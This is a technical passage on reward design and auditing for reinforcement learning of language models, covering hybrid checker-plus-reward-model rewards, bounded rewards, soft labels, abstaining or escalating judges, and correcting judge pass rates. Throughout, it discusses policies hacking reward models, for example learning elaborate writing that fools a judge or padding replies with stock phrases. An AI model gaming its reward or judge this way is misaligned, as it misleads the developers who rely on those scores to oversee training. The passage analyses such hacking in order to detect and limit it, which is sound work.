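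Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, designed a reward called HERO for mathematics, where a program can check many final answers but rejects some correct ones. On 750 answers to 250 problems that are hard to verify, the best rule-based checker they tested passed 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones at the lowest threshold they tried. At the highest, it passed 62% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones, which was worse than the checker on both counts.

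HERO therefore lets the checker decide the large differences in reward and the reward model the small ones. It separates the answers to a prompt into those that passed and those that failed, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set:

*u* = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score − lowest score).

A failed answer earns −α + 2α*u*, and a passing answer earns 1 − β + 2β*u*. If α and β are both 0.05, failed answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05. The definition allows α and β to be as large as 1, but the two ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only if α + β is less than 1.

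Suppose a checker passes three of the eight answers from the earlier example, those scored 0.97, 0.95 and 0.62. They receive rewards of 1.05, 1.04 and 0.95. The answer scored 0.93 fails the check, so it receives only 0.05, and a higher score from the reward model couldn't move it out of the lower band.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, because Tao and colleagues take a wide spread as a sign that a prompt is difficult and informative. It multiplies every reward for a prompt by

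*w* = 0.5 + 1.5 × sigmoid(5 × (spread − average spread)),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores. The weight is 1.25 for a typical prompt and stays between 0.5 and 2.

Tao and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with each of its components. The table shows average accuracy on four tests that a program can grade and two that need a language model as the grader:

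| Policy and training problems | Easy to verify: reward model | Checker | HERO | Hard to verify: reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to verify | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 30.3% | 32.6% |
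| OctoThinker-8B, hard to verify | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% | 30.9% | 27.8% | 34.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6% | 35.4% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

HERO has the highest average in all 12 comparisons, but its lead is less consistent on individual tests. On the 250 problems of HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests, HERO scored below at least one of its components in two of the six training settings. On each of the four easy tests, the Qwen results for the reward model are the same after training on hard problems as after training on mixed problems, which suggests a copying error in one row.

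Most of the benefit on the easy tests came from ranking the failed answers. When Tao and colleagues graded only those answers and gave every passing answer the same reward, Qwen scored 61.4%, nearly as high as with the full method. This makes sense if the checker rejects many correct answers, because the reward model can then pick out some of them. A reward model ten times larger made little difference.

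HERO is weakest when every answer in a group fails. The reward model alone then determines the ranking, and the rescaling stretches its scores across the whole band even if they barely differ. If the training code also divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, α cancels out. The band is meant to keep the reward model's influence small, but the updates then become as large as those from real passes and fails, as happened with the small extra reward in Wang's household tasks. The prompt weight *w* would cancel in the same way. Adding *w* raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on a hard one, but a gain of 3.8 points on 250 problems could be due to chance.

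### Rewards that level off

Without a checker, a developer can still limit how much a high score pays. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward, which compares each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = sigmoid(score − reference score).

Subtracting the reference's score from the answer's cancels the unknown constant in each prompt's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of this difference is the probability that a rater prefers the answer to the reference. With several references, the results are averaged.

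Fu and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict rewards and supplies the baseline. They want a bounded reward because the critic is trained to minimize squared error, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training. Its poor predictions then make the policy updates erratic.

The reward is a sigmoid of the gap between the policy's score and its references' scores. It is designed to level off because reward models become less trustworthy at high scores. The policy starts out about as good as its references, so the gap begins near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising the score by a small amount *d* adds 0.25*d* to the reward there, but only 0.018*d* at a gap of 4 and 0.0025*d* at a gap of 6. The policy therefore learns quickly at first and later gains almost nothing by pushing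 its scores higher.

The experiments support both ideas. With Gemma2-2B as the policy, ordinary PPO led to hacking once the average raw score passed about 6. Capping the score reduced the problem. Under the sigmoid reward, the raw score never reached that level, and the policy had the highest win rate at the end of training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. A shifted curve that rose slowly and then flattened abruptly still led to hacking, so a bound alone wasn't enough.

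Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that the sigmoid gives the policy's updates the lowest variance of any smooth increasing function with values between 0 and 1. This can't be right, since the sigmoid multiplied by one half is also such a function and produces a quarter of the variance. The case for the sigmoid therefore depends on the experiments, which used PPO. Group normalization would undo much of the sigmoid's levelling off, because it would widen the small differences between high rewards again.

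*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the same probability as the reward. The reason is that the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). If β is 1 and the reward is log *p*, this factor is *p*. By Bayes' rule, the best policy then has the same distribution of answers as the starting model would have after discarding every answer that raters would not prefer to the reference.

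The table shows how much extra reward an answer earns when its probability of beating the reference rises:

| Rise in probability | Raw score | Log of the probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.31 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The raw score gives slightly more reward for improving an excellent answer from 0.99 to 0.999 than for turning an even chance of winning into a likely win. With β at 1, it would make the better of those two answers ten times as likely relative to the other, while using the plain probability or its logarithm would make it only 1% more likely. These two transformed rewards differ at the bottom of the range, where the logarithm has no lower limit. It therefore strongly rewards making a terrible answer less terrible, which the plain probability barely rewards.

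The logarithm is also useful when an answer has to meet several requirements, such as being both helpful and harmless. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the summed reward is the log-probability that the answer meets every requirement. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.9 for each requirement, and another has 0.45 for one and 0.99 for the other. The raw scores add up to about 4.4 for both answers, because the second answer's high score on one requirement makes up for its low score on the other. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the summed logarithms favour the first answer.

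This interpretation assumes that, for a given answer, the judgements on the different requirements are independent. If an answer has a 0.9 probability of meeting each of five requirements, the product is 0.59, but the true probability of meeting all five could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two requirements ever fail together, to 0.9, if all five always fail together. A developer can't tell where in that range it lies from separate reward models, since each covers only one requirement.

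In tests with a small PaLM 2 model, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that summing the logarithms improved combined helpfulness and harmlessness at every strength of KL penalty they tried, with less reward hacking than with raw scores. But Fu and colleagues saw hacking under the log reward at about the same raw score as under ordinary PPO. The choice of reference may explain why the log reward didn't help there. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference for helpfulness, but refusals such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. Fu and colleagues used the 85th percentile for the log reward, so most answers in their test began below the reference, where the logarithm is close to a straight line, and the reward levelled off later.

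### Softer labels for the reward model

Developers can also choose between probabilities and verdicts when they label a reward model's training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early project to replace human judgements of harmfulness with a language model's, used probabilities. A feedback model compared two answers against one of 16 written principles and chose the less harmful answer. Its probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" became the labels for about 183,000 comparisons used to train a reward model.

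These soft labels gave much better results than rounding each probability to 0 or 1. The developers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Then they let the feedback model reason before choosing. Its reasoning usually included a verdict on which answer was better, so the probability that followed was nearly always close to 0 or 1 and no longer calibrated. Policies trained on the resulting reward model gave more extreme answers.

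The developers responded by clamping the probabilities. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a score difference of 4.6 between two answers, while a label of 0.6 trains it towards a difference of only 0.4. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, smaller reward differences also keep the policy closer to its starting point.

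Clamping doesn't restore calibration. If nearly all the probabilities are extreme, nearly all the labels become 0.4 or 0.6, so the reward model still learns from verdicts, only less confident ones. Averaging over several samples of reasoning could have produced graded labels, but with several times as much compute. The evidence for clamping is also informal, since the developers describe the improvement as qualitative. Long training still led to reward hacking, and policies added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

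Human raters can supply graded labels by saying how much better one answer is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The training code can then use 0.75 as the label. If the grades are right on average, the expected loss is the same as with yes-or-no labels, but each label contains less noise. Probability rewards have the same advantage over sampled verdicts at the next stage, when the reward model is used.

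Without such an instruction, developers have guessed the numbers, for example by assigning "significantly better" a probability of 0.95 or requiring a score difference of 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns the cut-offs between grades from data, together with the scores. If *s* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the probability that a rater chooses a given grade or a lower one is sigmoid(cut-off − *s*), where the cut-off marks the top of that grade.

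Suppose there are five grades with cut-offs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A scores 1 higher than B. The model then predicts these grades for A:

| Much worse | Slightly worse | About equal | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 20% | 35% | 27% |

Training raises the probability of the grade the rater chose. A second version adds a penalty for every cut-off that *s* falls on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes increase the loss more. Both versions need a limit on the size of the scores, because if the scores fit every grade in the data, multiplying all the scores and cut-offs by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss.

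Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method is at least as accurate as the hand-set methods and predicts within one grade of the rater's choice about 85% of the time. The 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters used each grade, since always predicting a middle grade could score nearly as well. The thresholds help only to interpret the labels, so the finished reward model still outputs an unbounded score with an unknown constant for each prompt, and a policy can exploit it like any other reward model. But the learned range for "about equal" could replace the hand-set tolerance in reward clustering.

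### Lower rewards for uncertain scores

A single score doesn't show whether the reward model was trained on many similar answers or is extrapolating. If the model also outputs a standard deviation, the developer can use a cautious estimate as the reward, such as the score minus one standard deviation. An answer scored 0.80 ± 0.02 then gets a reward of 0.78 and ranks ahead of one scored 0.90 ± 0.20, which gets 0.70.

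In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use ordinary preference pairs to train a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. To predict which answer a rater will prefer, the training code draws many possible score differences from the two answers' distributions and averages their sigmoids. Large standard deviations pull this average towards 0.5, which can lower the loss where raters contradict each other. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels, the model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell. It was also 48–110% higher on mathematics, law and foreign-language data than on familiar chat data.

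Their reward is the mean of an answer's score distribution minus a multiple of that distribution's average overlap with those of up to 10,000 earlier answers. They chose this over the simple lower estimate above because, they argue, a standard deviation of 10 means little if scores differ by 10,000.

By this measure, two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, 0.61 if the means differ by 2, and 0.01 if they differ by 6. An answer with an unusually high score therefore overlaps with few others and receives almost no penalty, although an extreme score is a common sign of hacking. A plain lower estimate wouldn't have this problem.

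The method still worked better than the alternatives in Sun and colleagues' test. A policy trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model began to hack the reward after about 1,500 steps, while one trained with the overlap penalty began after about 3,000 and reached a higher peak quality. They measured quality with a second reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data. That model would not have detected flaws common to both halves, so hacking may have started earlier in both runs.

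### Judges that can answer "unsure"

A judge with two thresholds can pass answers above the upper one, fail answers below the lower one and abstain in between. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set such thresholds to limit the error rate. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and they calculate its uncertainty from the probabilities of "True" and "False". If the uncertainty is low enough, they accept the verdict. Otherwise, the judge gets three web search results and tries again, with a separate threshold. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains.

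Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds using questions with known answers. For each candidate pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the mistakes among them, then calculate the highest true error rate compatible with those counts at 95% confidence. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this upper limit below a target. With a target of 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, at most four may be wrong.

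The observed error rate stayed within the target in every test, but the judge often had to abstain. With a target of 10%, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge decided 78% of cases on TriviaQA and 26% on the harder HotpotQA. With a target of 20% on HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter judge decided 5% of cases without web search and 74% with it.

The target limits the error rate across all accepted verdicts, so the error rate among passes can be much higher. For example, a judge that decides 1,000 cases with 100 mistakes meets a target of 10%. If it passed only 200 answers and all the mistakes are among them, half of the passes are wrong. A developer who wants to use passes as rewards should bound the error rate among passes instead.

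The 95% confidence also applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, whereas Badshah and colleagues search over many pairs and keep the best. They describe a stricter version that corrects for the search, but it lowers the share of decided cases on HotpotQA from 74% to 30% at a target of 20%, and on another set of questions from 82% to 5%. They use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results because those met the target in practice.

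A cheap judge can pass uncertain cases to a better one instead of abstaining. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decides. In a test on 1,610 pairs of answers with a threshold of 0.9, 31% of the cases went to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

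A developer who knew the cost of an error and of a second opinion could set the threshold by the cost rule. Li, Miao and colleagues instead choose the lowest threshold that keeps accuracy within two points of GPT-6's, allowing for chance in a sample of about 100 labelled pairs. They tested this rule on 570 pairs from two new sources, where JEV alone was right 76% of the time and GPT-6 90%. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. The loss of accuracy stayed within two points in these tests, but the rule isn't proven to keep it there. The loss is also measured against GPT-6's accuracy, so the method can't correct mistakes that both judges make.

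### Why the error limits fail during training

Neither limit is guaranteed to hold when a policy is trained against the judge. Badshah and colleagues' proof assumes that the answers being judged come from the same source as the labelled ones, and they state that a different answering model requires new thresholds. Each training update makes the policy a different model. Li, Miao and colleagues tested JEV only on finished answers, so their results don't establish a tolerance for a policy that adapts to it.

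The changes also tend to be harmful, because the policy gets the highest reward from confident passes, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that 1% of accepted verdicts are confident passes for bad answers that share some feature. If training makes such answers 30 times as common relative to the rest, they account for 23% of accepted verdicts, which exceeds a 10% limit on errors. The judge doesn't abstain on these answers or escalate them, because its confidence scores for them are high.

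JEV has a weakness of this kind. When the wrong answer in a pair was more elaborately written than the right one, 7.9% of its verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A policy could easily learn to write more elaborately. The stronger judge would rarely correct the resulting errors unless the developer also sent it a random sample of the confident cases.

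The developer must also decide what reward an "unsure" earns. If it earns 0.5, a policy that is right 30% of the time can raise its reward by writing answers that the judge can't assess. If it earns 0, the policy has no reason to be obscure, but it loses reward for correct answers that are hard to judge. Dropping these answers from training avoids both problems, but the policy then learns only from cases where the judge is confident, including those where the judge is wrong. The developer can also escalate these answers for further review, which, unlike the other three options, adds information.

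Recalibrating on the current policy's answers restores the limit, but only for that version of the policy. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 accepted verdicts with no mistakes, and many more if there are any. Each recalibration also has up to a 5% chance of giving a wrong limit, so a developer who recalibrates 20 times during training should expect up to one wrong limit on average.

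## What an auditor can check

An outside reviewer can test a single verdict. If the reward model passes an answer that a competent person finds bad, the reviewer can read the answer and work out which of them is wrong. If the model is wrong, that one error doesn't show how often it fails, but the developer has to explain it. The reviewer can't use a single answer to test a stated probability such as 0.62.

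Even a small group of answers can be informative. The eight answers scored from 0.97 to 0.05 should include 5.2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. If raters find only two good ones, either the probabilities are wrong or something with about a 0.3% chance has happened. The 0.3% figure assumes that the reward model's errors are independent, which is doubtful for answers to one prompt, because a single error in processing the question may distort all eight scores. A reviewer should therefore spread the labels over many prompts.

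An auditor can recompute every verdict from the probabilities and the threshold, provided that the log stores enough digits, but cannot recover the probabilities from the verdicts. With a threshold of 0.50, for example, logging a score of 0.496 as 0.50 would turn a fail into a pass. To reproduce a sampled verdict, the auditor also needs the random number used to draw it.

### Correcting a pass rate

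Developers often report the share of answers that a judge passes as if it were the share that are good. To correct it, a reviewer needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers that pass, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that fail. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. If a share θ of the answers are good, then

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

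Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of a policy's answers. The true share of good answers is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. Bad answers that pass add 11 percentage points to the pass rate, and good answers that fail remove 4. For this judge, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 89% of the answers are good and too low when more than 89% are.

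An auditor can also use the formula to detect some changes in the judge's error rates without new labels. This judge should pass 40% of the answers if all are bad and 95% if all are good. A pass rate of 97% over a large sample would imply that more than 100% of the answers are good, so the sensitivity or specificity must have changed. This could happen if a policy had found a reliable way to pass with bad answers, but the change could go unnoticed if the pass rate stayed below 95%.

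Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from labelled answers, so the confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. With *n* judged answers, *m*₁ labelled good answers and *m*₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *r* is the pass rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. If the judge scored 1,000 answers and the developer labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.82, including Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples. An interval around the raw pass rate would run only from 0.78 to 0.82 and miss the corrected estimate entirely. Judging millions of further answers without labelling any would narrow the corrected interval only to 0.66–0.81.

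The denominator is *J*, which measures how much of the training signal survives random grading errors. As *J* approaches zero, the interval grows without limit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution only when *J* isn't zero. Even with a usable judge, the corrected result may not support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the measured difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

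A judge that looks for faults needs the same scrutiny. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known fault patterns in agents that handle transactions, and argues that when such a judge reports no faults, the true rate could be anything. This holds if the judge never recognizes some kinds of fault, because those could be common and it would still report none. The claim is too strong if the judge catches a random fifth of all faults, because 1,000 answers without a flag would then put the true rate below about 1.5%.

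### When the error rates don't carry over

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid if the share of good answers changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where they differed between two models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

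| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for all the models gave a worse estimate than the raw result, with an interval that excluded the true value. Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of good answers in a labelled sample and uses the verdicts only to adjust for how that sample differs from the rest. When the judge is poor, the method gives the verdicts little weight. Here it put the right model ahead but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model compared, along with the difference in *J* and its confidence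 interval.

Two checkpoints of one policy also count as two different models. A developer who measures a judge's error rates before training and uses them to show that training helped is making the same assumption that failed here, that the error rates carry over from one model to another.

### How many labels a check takes

To estimate a share *p* to within *d* with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs about

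1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

labelled answers, if they are a random sample.

| What the reviewer estimates | Margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers among those scored 0.9 | 3 points | 384 |
| Share of good answers among those scored 0.5 | 3 points | 1,067 |
| The same for ten scores from 0.05 to 0.95 | 3 points each | about 7,150 |
| A false positive rate of 20% | 3 points | 683 bad answers |
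| A false positive rate of 1% | 0.5 points | about 1,520 bad answers |

The last two rows count only bad answers, which reviewers have to find by labelling. If 30% of the policy's answers are bad, finding 1,520 of them takes about 5,070 labels, and if 10% are bad it takes about 15,200. Using deliberately written bad answers takes less work, but the false positive rate on them may differ from the rate on the policy's own bad answers.

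Better reward models take more labeled data to check. An auditor needs about 140 bad answers to estimate a false positive rate of 10% to within half its value, and about 1,520 if the rate is 1%. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) argues that the number of labels needed rises faster for calibration. If the tolerated calibration error shrinks in proportion to a model's error rate, the number of labels grows with the inverse square of that rate, so a tenfold reduction in errors requires about a hundred times as many labels. On the 14,042 questions of the benchmark MMLU, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at roughly 0.03 for calibration error and 0.006 for accuracy. The ratio between these two figures is only a rough guide, because the formula for calibration omits an unknown constant.

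Wang also proves that unlabelled data can't show whether scores are calibrated. Suppose answers scored 0.75 are good 75% of the time in one collection and 25% of the time in another, but the collections are otherwise identical. Any check that ignores the labels must return the same result for both. A second judge doesn't avoid this problem unless its error rates have already been measured using labels.

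Choosing which answers to label helps. Wang's method first finds the scores at which a model is overconfident or underconfident, then measures the size of the error there. With 2,000 labels from MMLU, its estimates for three models were off by less than 0.01. A reviewer needs the logged probabilities to do this, because with verdicts alone they can only choose whether to label more passes or more fails.

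### Using a correction on a new kind of task

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to fit a correction such as Platt scaling once and use it everywhere. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this approach across eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization and programming. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, answered 40 questions in each domain, and thirteen judges wrote the probability that each answer was correct. The judges were eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four models with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fixed rules, such as running unit tests on code, determined whether an answer was correct, with a small model deciding borderline cases in two domains.

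They split each domain's questions into groups of 24 and 16. For every judge and every ordered pair of domains, they fitted a correction on 24 questions from the first domain and tested it on 24 from the second. They used the second domain's other 16 questions to try to predict whether the transfer would work, and also to fit a correction directly. The eight smaller judges gave 448 transfers. The other judges, and a repeat with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, brought the total to 1,176. The table shows the results for the first 448:

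| Correction | Average change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.393 | |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from one other domain | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |
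| Temperature scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new domain did slightly better than labels from seven other domains. Temperature scaling probably transfers better than Platt scaling because the second parameter that Platt scaling fits partly reflects how often answers were correct in the original domain.

Before correction, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 0.5 to every answer. The best method lowered it to 0.243, so it mostly made extremely overconfident judges less confident. Platt scaling from another domain seemed riskier for better judges. It worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average from 0.232 to 0.284. Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new domain improved the average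 for both the four judges and Claude. The evidence that better judges face more risk is suggestive at most, because Claude was the only judge of its strength and each transfer had only 24 test questions.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between domains, such as 80% correct answers in one and 40% in another, could predict when Platt scaling does harm. The correlation between this accuracy gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the answers from Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.09.

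An auditor cannot tell from the accuracy gap between two domains whether a judge's probabilities are calibrated in both. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers 0.25 and half 0.75 in each of three domains. In the original domain and the second, these probabilities are exactly right. In the third, the answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 only 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains, so the gap is zero, but the calibration error is 0 in the second domain and 0.5 in the third. A large gap can also be harmless if the judge's average score falls along with accuracy.

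The gap, minus any shift in the average score, helps set a lower limit on calibration error. Afrin and Shihab turned this limit into a test that rejects a bad transfer with a guaranteed error rate. In simulations, the test detected no harmful transfers with 256 labels per domain and only 13% with 1,024. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labels from the new domain did predict a high Brier score after correction, so those labels helped both to warn of poor results and to correct the judge.

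Whether a correction transfers also depends on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a judge by adding an output layer to a 27-billion-parameter language model and training it to give probabilities for listed options. They compared it with token probabilities from the same underlying model. For each, they fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to mathematical problems and measured ECE elsewhere:

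| Domain | Trained layer: before | After | Token probabilities: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

In all four domains, the correction fitted on mathematics improved the trained layer but made the token probabilities worse. The trained layer was still weak on programming. Before correction, only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were right, perhaps because a judge that doesn't run the code misses rare failures. Fitting the correction on 100 programming labels instead of on mathematics reduced the ECE to 0.090.

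### Fresh labels during training

A policy's answers keep changing during training, so scoring them is like scoring answers from a new domain. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers gives inconsistent estimates for the updated policy. An auditor can detect the problem with fresh labels, but probabilities and verdicts are sensitive to different changes.

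If only the share of good answers changes, a verdict's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but probabilities lose their calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their correction on answers of which 36% were correct. If a score of 0.8 was exactly right for those answers, then by Bayes' rule the same score would mean a 59% chance of being correct among answers of which only 17% are correct. Conversely, if training favours high-scoring answers and nothing else, exactly calibrated scores stay calibrated, but a growing share of the remaining bad answers have high scores, so the verdict's false positive rate rises.

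Agnihotri and Kapoor could observe such changes directly because they trained on mathematics and logged whether each answer was correct. With the full set of training problems, their judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. They then trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed. In that run, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

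With only verdicts from that second run, a reviewer who tracked just the pass rate or just the false positive rate would have seen little cause for concern. The judge passed 9–10% of wrong answers throughout and, at a threshold of 0.5, 65% of correct ones. Those figures imply a pass rate of about 19%, close to the 17% of answers that were actually correct, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But about four in ten of the passed answers would have been wrong.

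When there is no answer key, the developer has to send a random sample of the current policy's answers to human raters at regular intervals. If the reward model outputs probabilities, the simplest test is to compare the number of good answers with the sum of the scores. If 200 answers have an average score of 0.28, about 56 should be good, with a standard deviation of at most 6.3. If only 17% are good, raters will find about 34, which is clear evidence that the scores are too high. As in binned ECE, overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this test. If the model outputs verdicts, the developer can use the same 200 labels, about 166 of them for bad answers, to estimate the false positive rate to within about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling from 9% but not a rise to 12%.

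An auditor can check some warning signs without labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track the distribution of scores, the share of rejected answers and disagreement among verifiers. An auditor can use these to decide what to label next, but not to tell whether a policy has improved or has learned to exploit the reward model.

### What a useful log contains

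A reward is a single number that doesn't show how an answer earned it. Verma therefore recommends storing the full text of each answer, every component of its reward and the version of the reward code, so that someone can rescore old answers after the code changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* treats prompts, thresholds and normalization as part of the reward and recommends versioning them with the model. For a choice between probabilities and verdicts, the log should contain at least these items:

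| Item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Prompt, full answer and policy checkpoint | New raters or another reward model can judge the same answer |
| Score before any correction | A reviewer can fit a new correction or try another threshold |
| Versions of the reward model, its prompt and the correction | A reviewer can reproduce the score |
| Threshold, verdict and any random draw | A reviewer can detect a changed threshold |
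| Reward after group normalization | A reviewer can see how strongly training reinforced the answer |
| Each rater's label, and how the developer chose the answer for labelling | A reviewer can measure disagreement and allow for selective sampling |

The probability adds only a few bytes to each record. The text takes up far more space, and Verma suggests keeping complete logs for evaluations and, if the volume is too large, a sample of the answers from training.

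### Who sets the threshold

Under the cost rule, choosing a threshold means judging how much harm a bad answer does, and the people who bear that harm may disagree with the engineer who set it. If the developer publishes only verdicts, everyone has to accept the engineer's judgement. If the developer publishes calibrated probabilities, a hospital and a games company could apply different thresholds to the same scores.

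A pass rate can also hide a change in the standard for passing. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 raises the number of passes among the eight answers from five to six, although no answer has improved. A developer could lower the threshold to keep the pass rate steady while its policy got worse. Recalibrating the scores can change the standard too, even with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The Platt correction that turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.2 also turns 0.62 into 0.46, so the fifth answer would fail.

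In Afrin and Shihab's audit, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of answers accepted at a threshold of 0.5 from 74% to 37%. They report that the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, with a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is 1, then 0.728 is too high, because the average would be only 0.69 even if every accepted answer were wrong. The fall in acceptances alone shows that a developer who recalibrates a judge has to reconsider the threshold too.

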